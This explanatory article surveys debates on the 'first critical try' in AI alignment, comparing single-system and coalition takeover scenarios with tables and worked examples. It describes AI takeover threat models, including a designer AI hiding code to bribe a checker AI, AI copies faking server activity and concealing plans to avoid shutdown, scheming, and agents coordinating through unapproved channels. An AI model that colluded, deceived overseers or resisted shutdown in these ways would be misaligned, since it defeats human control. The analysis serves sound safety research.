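# Critical points defined for populations of AI systems

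## What a first critical try is

In debates about the risks of artificial intelligence, a first critical try is the first time people run AI that could cause an irreversible catastrophe. Before then, even a hostile AI system is too weak to do lasting damage. The critical point is when AI systems become able to cause such a catastrophe, so that avoiding it begins to depend on what they do.

The idea of a first critical try comes from work on alignment, the attempt to build AI systems that pursue the goals their developers intend. Engineers mostly get hard things right by failing, finding out why and trying again. If a failure of alignment could end human control for good, that method stops working at the stage where people need it most. In most accounts, one system is strong enough to take over alone. It is much less clear what a first critical try would be in a world with many AI systems,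 none of them that strong.

### The claim that alignment must work the first time

The best-known statement of the idea is the third item in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022), who co-founded the nonprofit, wrote the list. He argues that alignment has to work on the "first critical try" at running AI at a dangerous level of intelligence, one at which an unaligned system would kill everyone on Earth. His standard for success is low, since an AGI would meet it by carrying out some vast engineering task with a less than even chance of killing over a billion people.

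Yudkowsky illustrates how much ability would be enough with examples that each involve a single system. One system could build molecular machinery and has its operators' permission to do so. Another has no permission, but could get onto the internet anyway and pay a human to put the ingredients together. A third could break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself.

Yudkowsky grants that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, but they cannot correct a theory after an error that has killed them. If people could jump back four years and start again each time an AGI destroyed the world, he thinks they would know within a century which of their ideas worked. He also thinks a textbook from a hundred years in the future, full of simple methods that work in practice, would probably let people build an aligned superintelligence (an AI far smarter than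 any human) in six months. On this view, alignment is possible in principle, and most of the danger comes from being unable to retry.

A first critical try is difficult both because failure would kill the observers and because safe tests take place under different conditions. Developers train an AI system by letting it act, scoring the results and adjusting the system. They cannot do this with actions that would kill the people doing the scoring, so they train the system in safe conditions and have to hope that it will also behave well in dangerous ones.

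Yudkowsky and Nate Soares pressed this point in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and readers discussed it under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The book divides time into Before, when AI is too weak to kill everyone, and After, when it "must never try to kill us, because it would succeed". In an online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares compare testing an AI Before with testing a co-worker, Bob, whom you might make dictator of your country. You could appoint Bob mock dictator of your town and watch for abuses of power. But good conduct there would be weak evidence of how he would behave as the real dictator, because the townspeople can still beat him up and take the job away, and he has no army to send against parliament.

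Critics have often read this as a claim that we can learn nothing from experiments before the critical try. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, replies that we do learn from them, and that the worry is whether we learn enough. The essay's main cases are space probes. NASA's Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when engineers sent it new software, in November 1982, to protect its failing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. NASA could send corrections only through that antenna, so it could not fix the mistake and never regained contact. The Mars Observer, which cost $813 million, fell silent three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines during eleven months of weightless flight, and exploded when the engine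 restarted. Tests on the ground could not reproduce that long a period of weightlessness.

The probes are good evidence that a project can rest on exact physics and long experience and still fail on the one attempt that counts, but they provide little evidence about how much carries over from weak AI systems to strong ones. The alignment researcher Sam Marks raises this objection in a comment under the essay. Marks accepts that there will be critical tries, but expects work with weaker systems to shift the odds of catastrophe substantially, and sees nothing in Yudkowsky's cases that bears on the size of that shift.

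### Decisive strategic advantage

A "dangerous level of intelligence" describes a mind, but whether that mind could overpower humanity also depends on the rest of the world, including its defences. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources that is big enough for complete world domination. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* stresses that whether a lead is big enough depends on the holder's situation. A technology that would have let someone take over the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also require much more than destruction, since a ruler perhaps has to be safe from future attacks too.

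Writers on AI risk tend to use "decisive strategic advantage" more loosely than Bostrom does, to mean the ability to disempower all humans if one tries. The looser sense suits the subject better because it covers an AI system that wipes out humanity and perishes in the same attack, which Bostrom's wording excludes.

Joe Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) uses this advantage to define when the try begins. Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, places it at the first point where people rely on the motives of AI systems to avoid catastrophe. Until then, people can rely on the systems being unable to cause a catastrophe, even if they try. Once the systems are able to, avoiding catastrophe depends on what they choose to do, and alignment is the work of getting that choice right.

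This definition is clear, but people may not know when the try is happening. Surviving it also doesn't end the danger, because someone may later build a more powerful system with the same advantage, and people would then have another try to survive. The boundary may also be blurred. An attempt at takeover has some probability of success, so a series of systems could each have better odds than the one before, without any particular system being the first to "have" the advantage.

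### Water bottles, volcanoes and the moon

Much of Carlsmith's essay separates the idea of a critical try from conclusions that people are quick to draw from it. For example, when you sip from a bottle of water you have just bought, you assume that it contains no deadly poison, and if you are wrong, you will die before you can learn from the mistake. The sip is a first critical try with respect to that assumption, as is any act that would be disastrous if an assumption behind it were false. Nobody worries about the sip because the assumption is almost certainly true.

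The demand for first-time success is also trivial in one sense. If you want never to get an upset stomach from bottled water, the first bottle has to be fine, and so does the second. That follows from the word "never" and has nothing to do with AI.

Carlsmith then raises the stakes to human extinction. A scientist plans a small, novel experiment near a supervolcano. If it set off an eruption that killed everyone, no one could learn from the error, yet the experiment may be perfectly reasonable if all the evidence indicates that it won't cause an eruption. The absence of retries shows how bad failure would be, but we need a separate argument for how likely it is.

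Suppose instead that the evidence is mixed and the scientist puts the chance of disaster at 10 per cent. Going ahead would be reckless, but the outcome might not depend on the scientist's skill, since every way of running the experiment may in fact be safe. Carlsmith thinks some decisions about AI could be like this. A developer might be unsure whether a system is scheming, that is, pretending to be aligned so as to gain power later. If ordinary training does not produce schemers, the developer would survive without having solved anything, but would still have taken an appalling risk.

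People can still learn from failures that fall short of the worst. For instance, they might catch an AI system attempting a takeover and study what went wrong. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published a plan on its alignment research blog that depends on this kind of learning. Its researchers would audit a system several times during training. If they found signs of misalignment, they would quickly look for the rough cause, rewind the later stage of training as far as necessary, and try again with what they had learned. The plan works as long as the audits catch the problem while people can still rewind.

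People sometimes get complicated things right the first time. Carlsmith's example is the moon landing. Engineers do this by practising where less is at stake, in conditions similar enough to the real ones to make them confident before the real attempt. NASA prepared for the Mars Observer in broadly the same way as for the moon landing, but the Mars Observer failed.

The disagreement is therefore about whether safe practice with AI can resemble the dangerous case closely enough. In a later essay, *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), Carlsmith calls the most fundamental problem "generalization without room for mistakes". An alignment researcher in the discussion under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* is fairly hopeful about it. There are many possible failures between one that leaks someone's private data and one that kills everyone, and this researcher expects people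 to see failures of growing size and learn from them which methods keep working as systems improve. Others in the thread answer that a capable system bent on takeover would have every reason not to reveal itself early, so success against the smaller problems might be little evidence of success against the one that matters. Both sides are extrapolating. The reply is stronger for a system that can already plan that far ahead and conceal its plans than for the clumsier systems that would presumably come first.

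According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), many people working with AI in the 2010s thought humanity might have to solve alignment on the first try or face extinction, but some researchers now think most of the work is done. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

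### One system or many

A decisive strategic advantage does not have to belong to a single AI agent. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools with little human direction. Carlsmith distinguishes four types of decisive strategic advantage.

| Type of advantage | Definition |
|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent could take over if it tried, without the cooperation of any other AI agent. |
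| Coordination | A set of AI agents would succeed if they coordinated to take over, and they are able to coordinate. |
| Short-term correlation | If a set of AI agents all sought power in harmful ways within a fairly short period, even without coordinating, nearly all humans would lose power. |
| Long-term correlation | If a set of AI agents all sought power in harmful ways within a fairly long period, even without coordinating, nearly all humans would lose power. |

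The table depends on what counts as one agent, since a developer can run thousands of copies of the same model. Carlsmith treats a group of copies as a single agent if they work towards the same outcome in the world and share a lineage. Clones of a selfish person would be separate agents because each looks after itself, while clones of an altruistic person would count as one because they all want the same things done. A friend with identical altruistic values would still be a separate agent, as would systems from two companies whose goals happen to match, because they don't share a lineage. Carlsmith also admits that the correlation types stretch the word "strategic", because agents that are not coordinating need not be carrying out a common strategy.

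A multipolar world is one in which power is spread over several AI systems or their owners, with none dominant. Yudkowsky used the word in *AGI Ruin* for an imagined world of 20 superintelligences with different goals, plus humanity. His account of the critical try has also broadened to allow for more than one system. His 2022 examples each concerned "something smart enough" to do a particular thing. The supplement to the 2025 book refers to "a superintelligence or set of superintelligences", and in the 2026 essay the threat is "a quantity of machine capability around that can kill you".

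The first critical try is harder to identify when it is defined by an amount of capability rather than by a single machine. One commenter under Yudkowsky's essay expects people to hand safety research over to AI systems, and points out that "the first critical try" could then mean the whole handover, the first moment when those systems could take over if they all conspired, or the superintelligence they eventually build. These may be years apart, and a precaution that suits one could come too late for another. If no single system could prevail, it is unclear whether the critical point applies to a group able to act together, to separate systems that go wrong in the same period, or to a whole society that gradually gives up control, or whether there is such a point at all.

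## The view that only a single system can be critical

The most familiar view is that people reach the critical point when they first run a single AI agent that could take over without help. Yudkowsky and Soares have made the fullest case for this view. They don't deny that several superintelligences could exist at once, but they expect the number to make no difference to humans.

### One system that outruns the world

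The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is mainly about a single artificial superintelligence. In *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a reviewer in The Argument restates the book's claim that humanity loses if people build an AI that is smarter than anyone who has ever lived, can carry out long-term plans, and has no particular preference for humans living happily. The reviewer thinks this is the strongest part of the book.

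MIRI's *The Problem*, an essay from the same year, explains why one system would be enough. MIRI suggests picturing a superintelligence as, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed and complete about two hundred years of scientific work every week. MIRI expects the AI to win because it would have better technology, just as a modern army would crush an eleventh-century one. Experiments take time however fast the experimenter thinks, so MIRI doesn't claim that technology would advance 10,000 times faster. But it expects the system to avoid much of the delay by planning each test as carefully as engineers plan a space probe, and by working with tiny machines or engineered microbes, which allow quicker experiments.

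An AI that is good at AI research could also improve itself, and each improvement would make the next one easier. It would also have reason to act early, because people could threaten it by building a second superintelligence with different goals. MIRI therefore expects it to eliminate all rivals if it can do so easily. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) likewise describes using a decisive advantage to shut down every other AI program by force. The world would then have what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-maker at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy.

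These arguments are more convincing about what a superintelligence could do than about how suddenly one would arrive. A commenter under the LessWrong copy of *The Problem* judges a takeover about three times less likely if people have three years to work with near-human AI before anything is obviously superintelligent. Other developers would also have time to catch up. Yudkowsky expected this in *AGI Ruin*, where he wrote that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to. The single-system view therefore needs an account of what happens when there are several systems.

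### Why several superintelligences might act as one

Yudkowsky thinks that in the multipolar world of *AGI Ruin*, the natural outcome is that the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other and leave humanity out, which would undermine any hope of setting them against each other. Humans could not join the bargaining because they cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code, and so could not tell which promises it would keep.

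Yudkowsky's example has two AI systems with absurd goals. One secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and its operators have it design molecular machinery. The other secretly wants paperclips, and the operators have it check the designs for danger. Without knowing what the checker wants, the designer can commit to giving half the universe to any checker that lets a dangerous design through. If the checker can verify that commitment, it does better by approving the design than by reporting it. For readers who distrust such promises, Yudkowsky offers a version without them. The designer hides code in its blueprint for a new superintelligence that would divide the universe between the two systems. The checker can read the code and see what it will get, but the humans can't.

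In his 2026 essay, Yudkowsky addresses the hope that other superintelligences would stop a rogue one to protect a law-abiding order that suits them all. He replies that people would get only one chance at this plan too, since everyone dies if it fails. He also uses bargaining theory to argue that it would fail. A deal is Pareto-optimal if no party could do better without another doing worse. If none of the superintelligences cares about humans, a deal that leaves us the Earth and its sunlight is not Pareto-optimal for them, because they could divide those resources among themselves. Yudkowsky expects such capable systems to find a better deal and share the gains fairly.

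The argument assumes that none of the 20 systems is aligned. If one of them cared about humans, it could bargain on their behalf, and the result would depend on how much bargaining power it had.

The systems must also be able to trust each other. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky, considers an ideal version in which AGIs read each other's code, negotiate, and adopt a shared set of goals. It probably won't work quite like that, because an explicit formula is unlikely to fully capture an AGI's values, and one AGI may be unsure whether another has shown it the code it really runs. Yudkowsky himself says that the designer's promise would not work between human-level minds. His argument is therefore strongest for systems far beyond us. It is much weaker for the first systems that could, in large numbers, threaten humanity, because they may not be able to verify anything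 about each other.

Even if the bargaining works, the staple-maker and the paperclip-maker remain two agents with different goals that cooperate because it is worthwhile. In Carlsmith's terms, they would have a coordination advantage, which falls under the rival view that a group can be critical. Only the hidden-code version produces one new agent that carries out the whole bargain.

### Is a million copies one agent or many?

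Copies of a model all have the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Whether the single-system view covers a takeover by a million copies depends on whether we count them as one system or many.

Carlsmith's test, described earlier, is whether the copies share a lineage and work towards the same impartial outcome. A goal is impartial if it doesn't depend on who holds it. For example, "cure malaria" is impartial, but "keep me running" is not, because "me" refers to something different in each copy. The table shows how the test applies to four cases in which, by assumption, the systems could disempower humanity together but no single running copy could.

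| Case | Same impartial goal? | Shared lineage? | Count | Type of advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies with one goal | Yes | Yes | One agent | Unilateral |
| Copies that each care about their own instance | No | Yes | Many agents | Coordination if they can cooperate; otherwise correlation at most |
| A model and the successor it trained to have its goals | Yes | Yes | One agent | Unilateral |
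| Similar systems from two developers | Perhaps | No | Two or more agents | Coordination if they can cooperate; otherwise correlation at most |

Suppose a takeover needs the work of a thousand copies. If they all want the same outcome, they are a single agent running in a thousand places, and the danger is the one Yudkowsky and Soares describe. If each copy instead cares about its own survival, the weights, computers and abilities are the same, but there are a thousand agents and none has a unilateral advantage.

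A successor trained by its predecessor may have entirely new weights, but it still counts as the same agent if it has the same goals. One generation could therefore begin a takeover and the next could finish it, with only one agent involved. If the training went wrong and gave the successor different goals, it would be a separate agent, and the older model would have its own alignment problem.

Whether a group of AI agents counts as one system or many affects how safe people should feel. If a takeover needs ten agents, and each independently has a one in ten chance of being willing to join, the probability that all ten are willing is one in ten billion. If the ten are copies with a single shared disposition, the probability is one in ten. For copies with separate goals, it would probably be in between, because they come from the same training.

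Nobody can apply the test without knowing what the systems want. When two customers use copies of the same model to negotiate against each other, the copies count as two agents if each is trying to get the best price for its customer, but may count as one if both are secretly working towards some outcome of their own. Developers would have to determine the systems' motives, which is the hard part of alignment, before they could count the agents. The test also ignores communication. A million copies on unconnected computers could count as one agent but be unable to combine their efforts, so they might have no decisive advantage. Carlsmith offers the test only as a rough one and says that his discussion mostly holds up under other ways of counting.

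The same problem arises in law. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical householder in 2030 who lets a Claude agent speed up a slow internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a GPT model, and sends a cluster of small Qwen models to examine the router and nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. The householder cannot find out which AI was responsible, or even how many were involved. The eighteen Claudes could count as one agent because they began as identical copies, or as eighteen because each had its own task and memory.

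Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity the law might need. "Thin" identity connects each action to a human who can answer for it. "Thick" identity sorts the AI systems themselves into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on the unit that did the harm. Neither the model nor the running instance will reliably serve as that unit, since a cluster of systems may share one goal or have several that conflict. They propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which humans own and AI systems run. It would hold money and computing power, and could act only through a secure digital certificate. The AI systems in charge would have good reason to share control only with others that had the same goals, and badly run A-corps would lose their resources and die out. Arbel and colleagues expect each surviving A-corp to behave as a single agent.

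Carlsmith would count systems from two developers as separate agents whatever their goals, whereas this way of counting could treat them as one unit inside an A-corp. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026), which deals with whether AI systems might be conscious and deserve moral protection, treats every running instance as a separate subject. It allows that instances sharing information might form a larger whole, and it would assess a system afresh after a major update. A million copies with one goal would then be one agent and a million subjects. The two counts can differ because one is of who would act together and the other is of who could suffer. The count of agents is the relevant one for the critical point, and lineage matters mainly as a clue to shared goals.

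Yudkowsky and Soares have themselves begun to write about groups of AI systems. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes swarms of OpenAI agents that debated, pressured one another and chose leaders. This behavior is hard to reconcile with the idea of a single agent carrying out a single plan.

### Keeping every system too weak to win alone

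The main reply to the single-system view is that people can prevent any one system from becoming strong enough to take over alone. No human today could take over the world without the cooperation of other humans. Carlsmith thinks we should keep AI agents in the same position by spreading power (including the power that AI provides) and continually improving defences, so that the rest of the world could always defeat any one agent. If this worked, there would never be a unilateral first critical try.

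Some writers expect power to spread without much effort. Naam (2026) argues in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* that frontier AI is not a natural monopoly, that concentrated power is the greatest risk, and that defenders of critical infrastructure need broad access to good models. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) takes seriously the possibility of a fairly stable world in which many AI systems compete and cooperate, even as they copy themselves in huge numbers. The market in late 2026 fits this picture. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #195* that OpenAI's newest public model equalled Anthropic's on one combined index of ability and was three points behind on another. But public models are weak evidence of what companies have in their laboratories.

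Research on competition between countries also gives reasons to doubt that one leader would gain a decisive lead. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage only if it could undermine its rivals' ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. It might gain no such advantage if AI spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that progress may be continuous, with no single step that puts one developer decisively ahead. These points apply less well to an AI system that has escaped human control, because it has no cities to retaliate against.

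Spreading power also helps only if defence can keep up with attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which favours deterrence between states over a race for monopoly, warns that attackers have a strong advantage in bioterrorism and in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If that advantage became large enough, one fairly ordinary system might be able to do irreversible damage, and wider access would increase the number of such systems.

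The reply could fail even where defence is strong if AI systems improve themselves rapidly. If a rival is always three months behind the leader and the capability of the best systems doubles every year, the leader's system is about 1.2 times as capable as the rival's. With the same delay, it is 8 times as capable if capability doubles every month, and about 8,000 times if it doubles every week. Nobody knows how large a ratio would be decisive, but a delay that is harmless at today's pace could produce an enormous gap in capability during an intelligence explosion, when AI systems rapidly build better AI systems.

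A leader could also make a temporary advantage permanent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of a company or country that secures rare minerals, chip materials and sites for power generation before anyone else sees their importance. An AI agent might gain power by copying itself onto more computers. Under Carlsmith's test, copies with the same goals count as one agent, so the agent could gain a unilateral advantage without becoming more intelligent.

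Forecasts of an intelligence explosion vary a good deal. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gives around a 20 per cent chance that one will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50 per cent. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gives a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. On any of these estimates, it would be rash to assume power will stay spread out by itself.

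Carlsmith expects that people will eventually need powerful AI agents to restrain other powerful AI agents, for example to stop a superintelligent hacker. This defence may prevent any single agent from taking over, but people would be relying on the defending agents not to join the agent they were meant to stop.

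## The view that a group able to act together is critical

If people have to rely on AI defenders in this way, the critical point may come when a set of AI agents first gains a coordination advantage, meaning it could take over by working together. *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* treats a single all-powerful agent as the special case where the set has only one member.

### How restraining one agent can empower several

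Carlsmith starts from a world where no AI agent can take over by itself and asks what keeps it that way. Ordinary human defences are enough against weak agents. As agents grow stronger and spread through the economy and the armed forces, Carlsmith expects other agents to do more of the defending. For example, people who cannot follow what a superintelligent assistant is doing may need another one to supervise it, and a country that faces an AI-run army may need one of its own.

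Carlsmith thinks that if AI development continues unabated, developers will probably build an agent, A, that would have a decisive strategic advantage if other powerful agents, B, C and D, did not oppose it. Only opposition from B, C and D then prevents A from taking over, so the four together have enough power to take over. B, C and D would not have to attack anyone, because A could take over if they merely stood aside.

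If the four can also coordinate, they have a coordination advantage, and from then on people depend on them not choosing to use it. More has to go wrong for a group to take over than for one agent, because every agent the plan needs must want to take part. But this kind of critical point is harder to avoid, because the obvious protection against one overpowerful agent is to surround it with other powerful agents, which helps to create the group.

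Some groups of people may already be in a similar position, at least within one country. An army could usually overthrow its government if all the soldiers agreed to. Carlsmith asks how much our comfort with such groups depends on their members' good intentions, and how much on other things that may not apply to AI. Soldiers who plot a coup, for example, have to sound out their colleagues one at a time, and any of them might report the plot. Copies of one AI model might be able to guess each other's answers without asking.

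### Whether the agents could combine

The argument fails at its first step if people can restrain A without relying on other agents, and Carlsmith sees several ways they might. AI systems that have no goals of their own could help. So could ordinary technology that humans can check for themselves. For example, a mathematical proof that a program has no flaws of a certain kind holds regardless of any AI agent's goals. In some areas, defence may be so much easier than attack that modest means are enough. Humans can also do part of the work, perhaps with help one day from detailed simulations of human brains. Carlsmith still finds reliance on powerful agents "worryingly hard to avoid".

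Even if people do rely on them, the agents may not be able to coordinate. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, borrows an illustration from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a mob of twenty faces one man with six bullets. The mob could overpower him if everyone rushed at once, but nobody wants to be among the first six, so the mob will fail if it cannot coordinate.

A, B, C and D would likewise have to discover that they were all willing, agree on terms and choose a moment, without alerting the humans who watch them. Carlsmith notes that they might need channels that are private or unintelligible to humans, and might not have any. He thinks preventing coordination is a neglected subject and may be an important line of defence against AI that is only somewhat superhuman. He doubts it would hold against highly superintelligent agents in settings that humans can't understand.

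Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, set out the conditions that make collusion between AI systems easier or harder.

| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
|---|---|
| Only a few systems have to take part | Many systems have to take part |
| Partial collusion is enough | A single defector can ruin the plan |
| The systems have similar histories and goals | They have different histories and opposed goals |
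| Any two systems can communicate | Information passes only through a few narrow channels |
| They make repeated decisions and see each other's actions | They make one-off decisions and see little |
| They all know that these conditions hold | They share little knowledge of their situation |

Drexler argues that good engineering favours the right-hand column anyway. To get reliable answers, developers will want several different systems to propose solutions and several others to look for faults, and one honest critic could expose a deception. His *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) extends the argument to large projects. Competing models would draft plans, humans would choose a plan with AI advice, specialised agents would carry out the steps, and separate systems would monitor the work.

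Drexler worked out these conditions for question-answering systems, which they suit well. An agent that works for days, remembers what it has done and shares a network with thousands of copies of itself is much closer to the left-hand column. Developers may also believe they have separated agents when they haven't. Greenblatt (2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 agents in separate test environments were using a message board that nobody had approved.

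Cutting the channels could also weaken oversight. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that coordination can strengthen oversight as well as harmful activity. If B notices A probing a power grid, people will want B to warn C and D at once, but A could use the same channel to send an offer.

One commenter under Carlsmith's essay distrusts this way of reasoning. The commenter argues that someone in the 1950s, told that everyone in 2024 would rely on an AI agent in their phone, might have feared that it could take control of the world. Yet nobody today worries that Siri will conspire to misdirect its users. Another commenter replies that Siri isn't capable of threatening coordination, but that by the time AI systems are capable of it, we may understand them well enough not to worry. Both would rather study real systems than reason from first principles, which is sensible as long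 as the study comes before the systems can coordinate in threatening ways.

### An illustration with five families of AI

An invented example shows how a group can become critical when none of its members ever does. Suppose humans hold 40 units of power and five families of AI systems hold *a* units each. Some families form a coalition against humanity, the rest side with the humans, and the side with more power wins. A coalition of *k* families therefore wins if *k* × *a* is greater than 40 + (5 − *k*) × *a*.

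The last column of the table adds the assumption that each family independently has a one in ten chance of being willing to join.

| Power of each family (*a*) | Smallest coalition that wins | Its power against everyone else's | Chance that enough families are willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | None | All five would lose, 35 to 40 | None |
| 12 | Five families | 60 to 40 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 20 | Four families | 80 to 60 | About 1 in 2,200 |
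| 45 | Three families | 135 to 130 | About 1 in 120 |

No family can win alone, however large *a* is, because the other four grow with it, so this world never reaches a critical point on the single-system view. On the group view, it reaches one when *a* passes 8, if all five families can coordinate. The danger keeps growing after that, because four families are enough once *a* passes about 13.3, and three are enough once it passes 40. A disposition shared by all the families would again raise the chance to one in ten in each of the last three rows.

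The example also shows that a coordination advantage can arrive earlier than Carlsmith's argument suggests. Humans could defeat any one family without help until *a* passes 40, so until then they don't need AI agents to restrain AI agents. But the five families together can win once *a* passes 8. The group therefore has enough power to win whenever humans depend on AI defenders, but it can also have enough before then.

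Real families would differ in size. Suppose one has 60 units and the other four have 10 each, the same total as five families of 20. The large family now needs only two of the small ones, and no coalition can win without it. People could concentrate on watching that one family, but misjudging it would be more dangerous.

The example also leaves out the losses from a failed attempt. If the humans shut down every family that joins a losing coalition, a family might need to be quite sure of the others before it joined. If it would lose three times as much from failure as it would gain from success, it would join only if the chance of success were above 75 per cent. When all five families are needed, it has to be about 93 per cent sure of each of the other four. When four are enough, it has to be about 76 per cent sure of each. A group might therefore be able to win long before any member was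 willing to start.

Other simplifications could matter as much. If the families outside the coalition stayed neutral, a single family of 45 would beat the humans alone. Some humans might help the coalition. Attack might be easier than defence, in which case a unit of power on one side would not cancel a unit on the other.

### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, has argued that AI systems could gain enough power through numbers alone, without being cleverer than people. He imagines a system that can do whatever a human can do working remotely from a computer. Developing such a system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so the developer could use the same machines to run an enormous number of copies.

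Karnofsky takes his figures from the researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecasts, which estimate how much computing power AI will need, partly by comparison with the human brain. He assumes that training the system takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running about 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves, and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population.

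Karnofsky expects the population to grow from there. The copies could earn money to rent more machines and look for ways to run more copies on the machines they had. Even if a developer had spent everything on training, he thinks investors who paid for a speculative project would pay at least as much again once it had worked.

Because people could still switch off the servers, Karnofsky argues that AI systems would try to get property where they were safe from this, for example by recruiting human allies to rent it for them, or by faking their activity so that a company's own servers seemed to be doing normal work. Until then they would mostly behave well, just as people planning a revolution avoid isolated, hopeless attacks. He doesn't think competition between companies and governments would help if the AI systems on all sides were willing to combine, because the outcome would then depend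 on the total resources of AI and of humanity.

Karnofsky assumes that the systems coordinate against humanity and asks only whether they would win. His calculation therefore supports the claim that a group could have enough power, but not the claim that it could act together. His argument is an example of the group view only if the copies have separate goals or systems from several developers take part.

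More recent figures suggest a smaller population, at least at first. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had enough hardware for about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90 per cent range from 400,000 to around 300 million. Epoch AI started from the roughly 19 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) that GPT-5 probably produced each day. Comparing this output with the speed of human thought gives 80 million workers, while comparing it with the number of tokens GPT-5 needed for software tasks that take people a known time gives between 2.4 and 24 million. The estimate covers only tasks that AI could do at the time.

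Epoch AI put OpenAI's capacity for running models at about 10²⁵ calculations a day. On Karnofsky's assumption about how much computation each system needs, that would support only about 1.2 million human-level systems. Performing 10³⁰ calculations at that rate would take more than 270 years. His 300 million copies would therefore need far more computing power than OpenAI was using in 2025. However, OpenAI's spending on computing had roughly doubled in the previous year, and a smaller population might matter a great deal if it worked on the right things. Seven million digital workers would be few compared with the world's workforce, but they could be assigned to AI research, and the leading AI companies had only about 10,000 employees between them.

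### A country of geniuses

Most definitions of dangerous AI describe how clever one system is, but *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, also includes the size of the population. Amodei defines "powerful AI" as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work on its own for days or weeks. The computers used to train it can also run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies can work separately or together, and he calls them a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

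Amodei then asks the reader to imagine being a national security adviser when such a country appears in about 2027. It has, say, 50 million inhabitants, each much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to think ten times as fast as a human, so together they do as much thinking as 500 million people. Amodei believes the country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. It could use existing robots, such as self-driving cars, or build more. It might not need robots at all, since people already carry out plenty of instructions from others they have never met.

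The figure of 50 million is Amodei's supposition. He predicts only "millions" of copies, and doesn't say at what number the country would become dangerous. Fortune's report on his essay, *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), was headlined with the claim that every AI cluster would have the brainpower of 50 million Nobel Prize winners.

He also considers the hope that many AI systems would keep one another in check. He replies that humans vary enormously, but AI companies use similar training methods, which could fail in the same way everywhere, and all the systems might derive from a handful of models. In the five-family example, such shared failures would bring the chance of a sufficient coalition closer to one in ten than to one in 100,000.

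The members of such a population might not need to be geniuses. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes that general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of weaker agents with complementary skills, much as a company can do things that none of its employees could do alone. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) applies the same idea to superintelligence, which might arise across a network of agents in a fully automated corporation. But it leaves open how far a group of copies of one language model would surpass its members in intelligence. If the copies all make the same mistakes, 50 million of them may be worth much less than 50 million different people.

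A country also needs a way to make decisions before it can choose to act. Goldstein describes how AI systems might acquire one in stages. They could start with small joint actions, such as strikes at companies that employ them, and then pool money for research that benefits them all. Later they might vote on common policies, pay for a police force to protect them, and eventually collect taxes. Very large AI corporations could be another route. Much of this would be visible, so people might have years of warning before such a group could act together. Goldstein adds that AI systems could fight without a government, as guerrillas do in civil wars, if they were organised well enough to disrupt human rule.

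### When a powerful group would fight

A group that could win a war might still prefer a deal. Goldstein analyses this choice using the bargaining model of war, which political scientists use to explain why most conflicts between countries end peacefully. In this model, two sides dispute a fixed stock of resources. War destroys part of the stock, and the winner takes what is left.

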